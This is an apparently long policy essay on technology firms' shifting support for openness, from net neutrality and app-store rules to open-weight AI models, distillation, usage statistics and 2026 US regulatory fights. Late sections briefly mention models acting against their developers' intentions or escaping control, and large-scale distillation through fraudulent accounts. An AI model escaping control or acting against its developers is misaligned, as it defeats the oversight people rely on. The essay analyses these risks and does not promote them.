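| Netflix | 2017 | Repeal of the 2015 rules | For keeping them, with less effort | Broadband (others') |
| Amazon, Apple, Microsoft | 2017 | Repeal of the 2015 rules | For keeping them | Broadband (others') |
| Facebook | 2017 | Sex-trafficking exception to Section 230 | For a costly rule | Hosting (own) |
| LinkedIn | 2017–22 | Scraping of public profiles | Against | Site data (own) |
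| Facebook | 2021 | Conditional Section 230 immunity | For a costly rule | Hosting (own) |
| Google | 2021 | Changes to Section 230 | For keeping immunity | Hosting (own) |
| Apple, Google | 2022 | Open App Markets Act | Against | App stores (own) |
| Microsoft | 2022 | Open App Markets Act | For | Phone app stores (others') |
| CCIA | 2023 | Restored net neutrality rules | For, but not for hosting or storage | Broadband (mostly others') |
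| Meta | 2024 | Access to iPhone features | For | Phone software (others') |
| Apple | 2025 | Digital Markets Act | Against | Phone software (own) |

If firms turn against openness as they grow, a firm's support for the same rule should weaken over time. Netflix's support did weaken, by its chief executive's account, and so did Google's between 2006 and 2015. But both went from campaigning to saying little, and neither publicly asked for repeal. Growth also doesn't explain why Microsoft signed the 2006 letter, or why Apple, Amazon and Microsoft defended the rules in 2017, when they were far larger than Netflix.

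The other explanation is that firms favour openness in the layers they depend on and resist it in the layer they sell. This explains why Apple wanted duties on broadband providers in 2017 but none on the iPhone in 2025. It also accounts for Microsoft's different treatment of phones and the Xbox, Meta's quarrel with Apple, and CCIA's taking both positions in one filing. Cisco fits too, since it sells equipment to broadband providers and joined other technology suppliers in opposing Title II in 2014.

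The layer explanation better predicts which side a firm takes, while growth helps explain how hard it fights. A large firm still prefers open broadband, but it can afford a toll that would stop a start-up, so it has less reason to spend political effort on the rule. The side it takes and the effort it makes both follow from the same commercial interest, and on this evidence "reversal" is a poor description of the lobbying. Apple and Meta mostly resisted new duties on their own systems. They had never asked governments to impose such duties, and they could oppose them without changing their view of broadband.

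Firms can also use the language of the open internet to defend layers they control. Knodel told Hendrix that internet services first used openness against the telephone companies' networks, and that the largest services now answer attempts to regulate their conduct by saying regulators are destroying the internet. Burcu Kilic, a digital trade researcher in the same conversation, said the companies had also worked to write protections for their business into trade agreements, which limit what other countries can regulate.

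A few cases fit neither explanation well. Google depended on mobile networks in 2010 and still agreed to exempt them from most rules. Its partnership with Verizon probably mattered more than its size, since Google needed carriers to sell Android phones. In 2021, Facebook and Google were both very large and both hosted other people's content, yet they disagreed about Section 230. Facebook also supported the sex-trafficking bill at a time when it badly needed friends in Congress, even though the bill reduced protection for its own business.

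## What AI companies took from open sources, and what new firms take from open weights

OpenAI started in December 2015, ten years after the FCC decided to stop requiring telephone companies to share their DSL lines. The old carrier rules can't explain its rise, so the claim that AI companies depend on openness has to rest on other kinds of openness. Some people make this claim about the leading laboratories, which used research, software and text that others had left open. It is also made about new firms today, which can build on open weights much as Google built on open protocols.

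### Published research, free software and web text

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Older designs read a passage one word at a time and tended to lose information from its beginning. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which processes a whole passage at once and calculates which earlier words matter most for the next one. They described it in a paper that anyone could read, and a year later OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design. Patents did little to prevent such reuse. *Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 economics working paper by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, suggests that much AI research may be too abstract to patent.

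The laboratories also trained their models with free software. Facebook released PyTorch, a set of tools for building and training neural networks, in 2017, and OpenAI adopted it as its standard in 2020. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) lists open-source programs at every later stage, including vLLM, which many companies use to run finished models for customers.

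The training text came mostly from the web. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, about 60 percent of the tokens in the training mix came from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. Another 22 percent came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 3 percent from Wikipedia. Unlike Google's researchers and PyTorch's developers, who had published their work for others to use, most of the people who wrote the web pages had only made them viewable in a browser. The laboratories relied on fair use, the copyright exception that had protected American search engines.

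Google needed this openness least. It had invented the transformer, employed many of the best researchers and had been copying the web for twenty years, so it could have built large language models without publishing anything. OpenAI had none of those advantages in 2018, nor did Anthropic when former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Open research therefore helped the newcomers most, as the free Bell patents had. It's less clear that OpenAI needed the 2017 paper, because researchers in Montreal had published the idea of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, three years earlier, and somebody else might well have taken the next step.

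### How the laboratories became less open

OpenAI said in its founding statement that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. But in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, wrote to Elon Musk and two other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI published the e-mail in March 2024, after Musk sued it.

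| Date | Model | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Weights in stages, the largest version after nine months |
| June 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | A detailed paper and access through an API |
| February 2023 | Meta's Llama | Weights for approved researchers, until somebody leaked them |
| March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Paid access, with no details of its size, data or training |
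| July 2023 | Meta's Llama 2 | Weights, free for most commercial uses |
| July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Weights of a model with 405 billion parameters |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Weights of two models under a permissive licence |

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model. Sutskever told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake, because powerful AI would be too dangerous to share. Both reasons favored withholding the details, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each one counted. Competition clearly mattered when OpenAI decided to release open weights again. In January 2025, days after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI released the open-weight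 gpt-oss models that August. Two days later it released GPT-5, a stronger model, without its weights.

Google also began to hold back research. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, had told staff that the company would publish papers only after turning the work into products. Competitors would then wait longer to read about the next idea as useful as the transformer.

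Meta was more open than either for several years. In 2022 it published the training logs of its large language model OPT, which recorded trial and error that laboratories usually keep private, but it did not release the largest version's weights to the public. Llama's weights appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking applications from researchers. Meta made the next versions available to most businesses instead of trying to regain control.

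Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta made its money from advertising, so cheap models threatened its competitors' income more than its own. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed system, as Meta depended on Apple's. Azoulay and colleagues add that openness attracts researchers and lets a company benefit from outsiders' improvements, but they call one large company's goodwill "a thin reed" on which to rest hopes for an open industry. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, and by 2026 its newest models were mainly closed.

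These policies can change again within months. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights since July, when Mozilla published the first edition of its report.

### Distillation and the charge of inconsistency

A developer can also learn from a model without having its weights. In distillation, it sends another company's model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used this method to build Alpaca for less than $600. They trained the smallest Llama model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its models' answers to develop competitors, so the researchers released Alpaca for academic use only.

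OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Critics called these complaints hypocritical, since the laboratories had trained on other people's work without asking. OpenAI had told a British House of Lords committee that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. In June 2025 a US judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books.

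The laboratories reply that distillation is different because the customer accepts a contract and then breaks it on an industrial scale, often under a false name. The laboratories also paid to develop the abilities that the distiller extracts. Anthropic says that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a biological weapon.

The appeal to contract is weaker than it looks, because many websites' terms also forbid copying. hiQ won against LinkedIn on the hacking law but lost over LinkedIn's user agreement. In June 2025, Reddit alleged that Anthropic had scraped users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms. Scale does not separate the two practices either. At an illustrative 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, while GPT-3 alone trained on 300 billion. But a finished model's answers are probably worth much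 more per token than ordinary web pages, since somebody has already paid to make the model useful.

A crawler reads pages that a site shows to everyone, whereas the distillers, if Anthropic is right, used fake accounts to get a service that the company had refused to sell in China. That deception justifies action against fraud, but it doesn't support a claim to own whatever other people learn from a model's answers. A laboratory that made such a claim would have trouble explaining why novelists and news sites don't have the same right. Meta's licence for Llama 2 raised the same problem by forbidding the use of the model's output to improve other language models. Meta dropped that restriction with Llama 3.1.

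Distillation is a separate issue from releasing weights. A company can distil a competitor's model and keep the resulting model closed, or release the weights of a model that it trained without distillation. Proposals in Washington to restrict distillation therefore don't by themselves justify limits on open weights.

### How much people use open-weight models

The figures Wheeler quoted in Brussels, which gave closed models 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, come from Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, economists at MIT and Georgia Tech. They studied OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Their data run from May to September 2025, according to MIT Sloan. Nagle also works with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, and co-wrote the $8.8 trillion estimate.

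Closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones. At that price, 80 percent of the tokens would bring in 96 percent of the revenue, so closed models' revenue share follows almost entirely from their token share and the price difference. Anyone may offer to run an open model, and Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices to competition between these hosts. They also found that customers often chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on standard tests. If those customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70 percent. Across the whole market, switching would have saved an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025.

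That extension needs caution because OpenRouter carried just under 1 percent of the market. Its customers probably favor open models more than most do, since the point of the service, Nagle told MIT Sloan, "is to be able to swap between models". The study leaves out chatbots such as ChatGPT, and including them would raise the closed share. It also leaves out models that companies run on their own machines or have adapted by further training, which would raise the open share.

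The usage figure is now out of date. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) puts open weights at 69 percent of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classified as open or closed. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway to AI models. Its report *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers usage from April to July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives the August figures, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports a further rise in October.

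| Gateway and period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | about 20% | about 4% |
| OpenRouter, one week in mid-2026 | 69% | not reported |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Vercel, reported in October 2026 | over 70% | not reported |

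Open models went from a small minority of the tokens on these gateways to a clear majority in about a year, but most of the money still went to closed models. In July Anthropic's models accounted for 65 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway and 30 percent of tokens. DeepSeek's V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of all tokens there at about a sixteenth of the average price. On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processing about eight times as many tokens a week as Claude Opus 5.5 in early December.

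Token counts are a poor measure of a model's value to its users. A cheap model that sorts a million customer messages can use more tokens than an expensive one that fixes a difficult bug. Vercel also counts only the models of four Chinese laboratories as open, which leaves out Llama and gpt-oss. Those laboratories serve their own models, so some of the traffic presumably goes to them, just as requests to Claude can go to Anthropic. Those customers are renting an open model without downloading it, though they could move to another host if the price rose.

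Neither gateway represents the market as a whole. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". It reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, said in November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for models its customers had adapted. That is more than 280 trillion a week, which exceeds OpenRouter's total, and the 2025 study's method would have missed all of it. But Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated purchases by American businesses in August spending data from the payments company Ramp, and the shift to open weights was minor (Fortune, *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, 2026).

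### Why customers still pay for closed models

Wheeler thinks developers stay with closed models because of switching costs. Nagle and Yue list these among several possible reasons, along with trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models, but their data can't separate them. The newer figures count against switching costs as the main reason, at least for firms that use a gateway. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their work to different models, yet spending on Anthropic held up. Vercel has an interest in reporting this because it sells easy switching. A firm that has built its product around one laboratory's API may also find it much harder to move.

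A simpler explanation is that the closed models are better at difficult work. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones on that index by an average of four months since January. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In September Mozilla reported that the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on another index and cost 60 percent as much. The top four models on Mozilla's chosen index were closed and the next four were open.

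Both comparisons may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 online analysis, compared results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

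In late 2026, open models were roughly four to ten months behind closed ones, depending on the test. That variation also weakens the $24.8 billion estimate. If standard tests overrate open models, some of the customers who seemed to be overpaying were getting better work for their money. Spending on Vercel's gateway is consistent with this. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens for programming, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the money.

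A lag of a few months matters little for many products. Software that summarises customers' e-mails doesn't need the best model, so a start-up can use an open one and charge less. But a start-up that sells a programming assistant may lose its customers if a competitor's model is half a year ahead.

### Firms that build on open weights

Within a month of the Llama leak, researchers and small companies had adapted the model to follow instructions, hold conversations and run on cheaper computers. By the end of 2023, 30 percent of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or on two models derived directly from it, according to Azoulay and colleagues. Most of these groups could not have afforded to train such a model from scratch. Customers still went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in large numbers.

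House committee chairs later named Airbnb and the maker of Cursor, a tool that writes software, in a report on Chinese models. Both companies have described their choices. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that it relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent because the model was "fast and cheap". Airbnb also used OpenAI's models, but less often in the finished product. Airbnb had been a large company for years, so its case shows an open-weight model saving an established firm money rather than helping a new one.

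Cursor comes closer to supporting the dependence claim. Its maker, Anysphere, first grew by selling access to closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others inside its programming software. Those suppliers then released competing programming tools. In March 2026 Anysphere released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning where it came from. After a user found a clue in the software, the company confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and one of its founders called the omission "a miss". An employee, Lee Robinson, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model had gone into the base and the rest into Anysphere's own training.

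By that account, the downloaded weights saved Anysphere about a quarter of the total computing, along with the work of collecting data and learning how to train the base model. Anthropic and OpenAI also could not set the price of the resulting product or withdraw it. But Anysphere had reported more than $1 billion in annual revenue by November 2025, when it was still selling mainly closed models. Like Uber on the App Store, it grew large on systems whose owners could have shut it out. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim. It supports the weak form better, since open weights let Anysphere depend less on its suppliers once they had become competitors.

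Open weights have also created a kind of company that could hardly exist without them. Together AI and Fireworks run other developers' models for customers and compete on price and speed, much as resellers in the 1970s leased AT&T's lines and resold the capacity. Customers benefit from this competition even if they never download a model. A closed laboratory can avoid it because the laboratory decides who may run its models.

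Many developers use open models without building them into products. In a survey of more than 950 developers that SlashData ran for Mozilla, 79 percent used open models, but only 51 percent had put one into a finished product, compared with 63 percent for closed models. SlashData blamed missing tools and support more than the quality of the models. Companies that sell closed models include the computers, updates and technical help.

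### What downloaded weights do not supply

Someone who downloads a model gets the result of one round of training. Azoulay and colleagues list six other things that a company needs to make money from models or to improve them:

- computing power for training;
- the means to run the model for many customers at once;
- safety work that satisfies regulators and buyers;
- tests for measuring progress;
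- training data that is not public;
- feedback from users, which helps to improve the next version.

The economists call these complementary assets. Their main prediction is that a few large companies will control them and that new firms will mostly build applications on those companies' models, as app developers do on smartphones.

Computing power is the most obvious barrier for a firm that wants to train its own model. Meta planned to own 350,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices, partly to train Llama. Although anyone could download Llama, only Meta could decide how to use those chips for the next version. Running a popular service is also expensive. The economists cite an informal estimate that running ChatGPT for a week might cost more than training GPT-4 had. A small firm can rent computers and pay only for what it uses, so running costs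 are a smaller obstacle to building an application than to offering a free chatbot worldwide.

Data may become scarcer and more expensive. Azoulay and colleagues expect companies with enough money and lawyers to gain if courts decide that training on copyrighted text requires permission. The established laboratories have already trained on the open web, and a newcomer might have to buy the text they copied. Users' corrections are another advantage for the companies that run popular services. When people run an open model on their own computers, its developer doesn't see what they asked or where the answers were wrong. Azoulay and colleagues thought it was too early to say how much such feedback would matter.

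Distribution remains difficult even with a good model and enough computers. Google can put its assistant in Chrome, Microsoft in Edge, and Meta in WhatsApp, while a start-up with equally good weights has to persuade each user to go somewhere new. The economists compare this with insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than twenty years after the patents on their formulations expired, because they have the brands and distribution.

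David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had reached a similar conclusion in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They accepted that open systems can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but argued that openness leaves computing power, data and skilled labour with a few large companies. They also argued that firms gain influence by giving software away. When students and start-ups learn PyTorch, Meta can more easily hire people who know its tools and take over what they build. The laboratories did benefit from free software, but some of it came from large companies that had their own reasons to release it.

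Events since 2024 have only partly followed the economists' forecast. They thought the best hope for an open industry was for one technology giant, namely Meta, to release open models when the others did not. Meta then largely withdrew from open releases, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai released weights that stayed within months of the best closed models. None of the three is as large as Google or Meta, so large companies have not kept everyone else out of model development. All three still needed access to thousands of advanced chips, which few start-ups can get.

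The forecast has held up better for revenue. On Vercel's gateway, the four largest closed laboratories' share of spending stayed at or above 93 percent for seven months, then fell to 89 percent in July 2026, when customers began to use Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 for expensive work. Both cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. If buyers keep paying such prices, open-weight laboratories will be able to fund more of their next round of training from sales, but they will also have a stronger commercial reason to withhold the next set of weights.

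## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic built their first models on published research and free software, and both now make most of their money selling access to closed models. Critics accuse them of asking governments to restrict the open models that undercut their prices. This accusation applies the lobbying version of the reversal claim to AI. It began well before 2026, when Chinese models made it urgent.

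### Licensing and California's SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain capability level and be able to revoke the licences. OpenAI added that month that companies and open-source projects should be free to build weaker models without a licence.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz distrusted that kind of exemption. In a 2024 Wall Street Journal op-ed, the firm argued that large companies could safely praise open models because the rules would take effect only when such a model became a competitive threat. It thought the true purpose of the regulation was "to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". As evidence it pointed to a new federal board on AI safety, whose 22 members included no start-ups, and to remarks by leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google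 DeepMind in favour of stricter controls, though those remarks do not establish the leaders' motives.

The op-ed also recalled Microsoft's campaign against Linux, which chief executive Steve Ballmer called "a cancer". The op-ed said we have the open internet because the open-source community pushed back. The dates don't fit, since Ballmer said this in 2001, eight years after CERN gave away the web's code. The episode is better evidence that a dominant firm may raise doubts about a free competitor's security for commercial reasons.

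SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over very serious harm. Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down a copy that a stranger has downloaded, and the bill's author limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control.

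Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed this bill, even though it contained rules that only incumbents could afford to follow. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it too. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Kimi K3 and the letter of 24 July

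In mid-July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The release alarmed investors, and policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Within days Axios reported that officials were again weighing limits. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises that report, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) gives more detail. Officials had considered most of the options in 2025:

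- The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts American firms' dealings with foreign organisations.
- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish a warning against using Chinese models.

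In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added another option, sanctions on foreign laboratories that had distilled American models. None of these options would have banned open weights directly. The liability rule might have come closest in practice, because it would have made companies that host free models liable for faults in how others had trained them.

The industry replied on 24 July with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which does not mention China or Moonshot. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

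NVIDIA and the other signers argue from the history of software. In the 1980s, they write, open-source pioneers challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet and many systems at large companies and the US military, and the signers say the country "now faces a similar choice" with AI. (The term "open source" dates from 1998, and the pioneers of the 1980s spoke of free software.)

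Open-source software is a closer precedent for open-weight models than net neutrality is, because developers release both code and weights voluntarily. The letter makes the transfer claim and the weak form of the dependence claim, but it omits the reversal claim, that successful firms turn against openness. Microsoft signed the letter and would have had difficulty endorsing the reversal claim, given Ballmer's past criticism of Linux.

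The signers also want the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. They oppose "premature restrictions on open models". They defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept the need for targeted legal and commercial remedies against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

Twenty-five organisations signed the letter at first. They included NVIDIA and Dell, which sell hardware; Microsoft, IBM and ServiceNow; developers of open models such as Mistral, Reflection and Meta; the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator; and Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them, but OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, after their absence had become news. Microsoft's copy of the NVIDIA letter had more than 270 signers by 3 August, including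 Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX.

Some later signers had opposed openness in earlier disputes, Comcast over file-sharing traffic and Cisco over Title II. Google signed alongside SerpApi, which it had sued for scraping. A broadband provider loses nothing when AI developers give away their weights, and it may save money on the models it uses. These signatures are consistent with firms favouring openness in the layers they buy from, and they are weak evidence that the firms believe in openness generally.

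OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing. The letter does not require anyone to release weights, and its passage on distillation leaves OpenAI free to pursue companies that copy its models unlawfully.

### Anthropic's three measures

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

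Amodei conceded that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition. He said this had never been his goal, and that a ban would address neither of the two dangers that worried him most.

The first danger is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it to gain military superiority or repress its own people. He wrote that this danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and that the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret for the Chinese army. The second danger is that people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves have serious alignment problems, acting against their developers' intentions. Open weights may increase this danger because nobody can easily monitor their use or withdraw them. But the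 attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He asked for three measures instead:

1. Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop the smuggling of chips.
2. Deter distillation on an industrial scale.
3. Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, open and closed, but exempt weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities.

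Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points on access, competition and customers' control. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He wanted testing to settle such questions.

Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, replied there that the second and third measures would burden cheaper rivals. He argued that Amodei, while opposing a ban on open models, wanted to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. Masnick said action against distillation "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts competitors, because tests would detect dangerous capabilities however a model had acquired them. He also expected mandatory testing to become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies could manage. He objected less to the chip controls, an older policy that does not target a business model.

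Masnick's argument about distillation works against Amodei's second danger but not the first. No American test would catch a model that a Chinese laboratory had trained in secret for the army. If distillation helps such laboratories keep up, deterring it would slow them down whether or not they publish their weights. It would also widen the gap between Claude and cheaper Chinese models, which would help Anthropic keep its prices up. Deterring distillation could therefore serve both national security and Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic's support for it does not show which the company cares about more.

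The company had pressed this issue before the letter appeared. In June it told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation attack on it so far. The administration later claimed that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Masnick was sceptical because Fable 5 had been available only briefly.

The chip controls that Masnick treated lightly might reduce the supply of open models more than the other two measures. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most capable open-weight models were Chinese in September, and their developers need advanced chips to train each new version. Chip controls also reduce NVIDIA's sales in China, so NVIDIA's and Anthropic's commercial interests conflict on chips as well as on open weights.

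The burden of testing on smaller firms would depend on where the government set the threshold. If the tests cost a hypothetical $2 million, they would add 2 percent to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but 200 percent to the cost of one that took $1 million. Amodei's exemption would spare the second developer, but not laboratories such as Moonshot that try to match the best closed models. Their open models threaten Anthropic's prices most. This result is close to what Andreessen Horowitz predicted in 2024.

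The same test would also be harder for an open model to pass. If a closed model helps with cyberattacks, its developer can add filters, watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer of an open model must assume someone will remove the safeguards, so the model has to be safe without them. If open models are more dangerous for this reason, treating them differently is justified. But a rule that applied equally to both could still block an open model and allow a closed one with the same abilities.

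Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because preventing them is in its interest too. If Chinese laboratories refused testing and kept publishing their models, the US government would have two choices. It could leave those models alone, but then the rule would restrain only American open developers. Or it could forbid Americans to use untested models, which would come close to the ban that Amodei said would not work.

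### Controls on closed models

The US government acted first against closed models. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that required a framework for testing advanced models before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, reports that the order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public temporarily lost access to them. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release in July.

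Conner called this a licensing system "voluntary" in name only. The government could enforce it because Anthropic and OpenAI ran the models on computers they controlled. An order against a published model would not have affected copies people had already downloaded.

The framework followed in early August. It lets developers submit closed models for review before release, on agreed security terms. Axios reported that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told industry executives on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open models. The framework's text was still secret on 13 October, when Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

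A voluntary framework was unlikely to restrain Moonshot or Alibaba, since it depends on companies wanting the American government's goodwill. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought that leaving open models out of the framework might help Chinese companies. In the summer of 2026, the closed laboratories faced more federal control than the open developers did, although critics had accused the closed laboratories of wanting the opposite.

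### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

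Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess laboratories and their models. The laboratories could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of their assessment. A federal judge would decide whether to halt the model, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, according to the cybersecurity newsletter *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

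Safety advocates complained that the bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it unfavourably with House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, and concluded that business interests had outweighed the company's safety concerns. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

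Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's proposals as a bill. He added that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

The draft fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic wants the government to shut out open models. Because the threshold is so high and a judge would make the decision, officials could block few models, open or closed. Those terms would suit a company whose own models the government had taken off the market four months earlier. Hashim may therefore be right about the influence of business interests, but here those interests favoured weaker government powers.

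The procedure also assumes that someone can still halt the model, so for open models the evaluation would have to come before release to be of much use.

### The House chairs' report

On 20 November Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had begun the investigation in April, three months before Kimi K3 was released. They also considered whether American firms had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

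The chairs think Chinese AI models are following the same course as network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In the foreword published with the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they recall that a House committee warned about both companies in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

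Some of the report's own evidence weakens the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models in more than a trivial way, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing. DoorDash said that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that most other uses could switch almost immediately. Both are much quicker than replacing radio equipment on rural towers.

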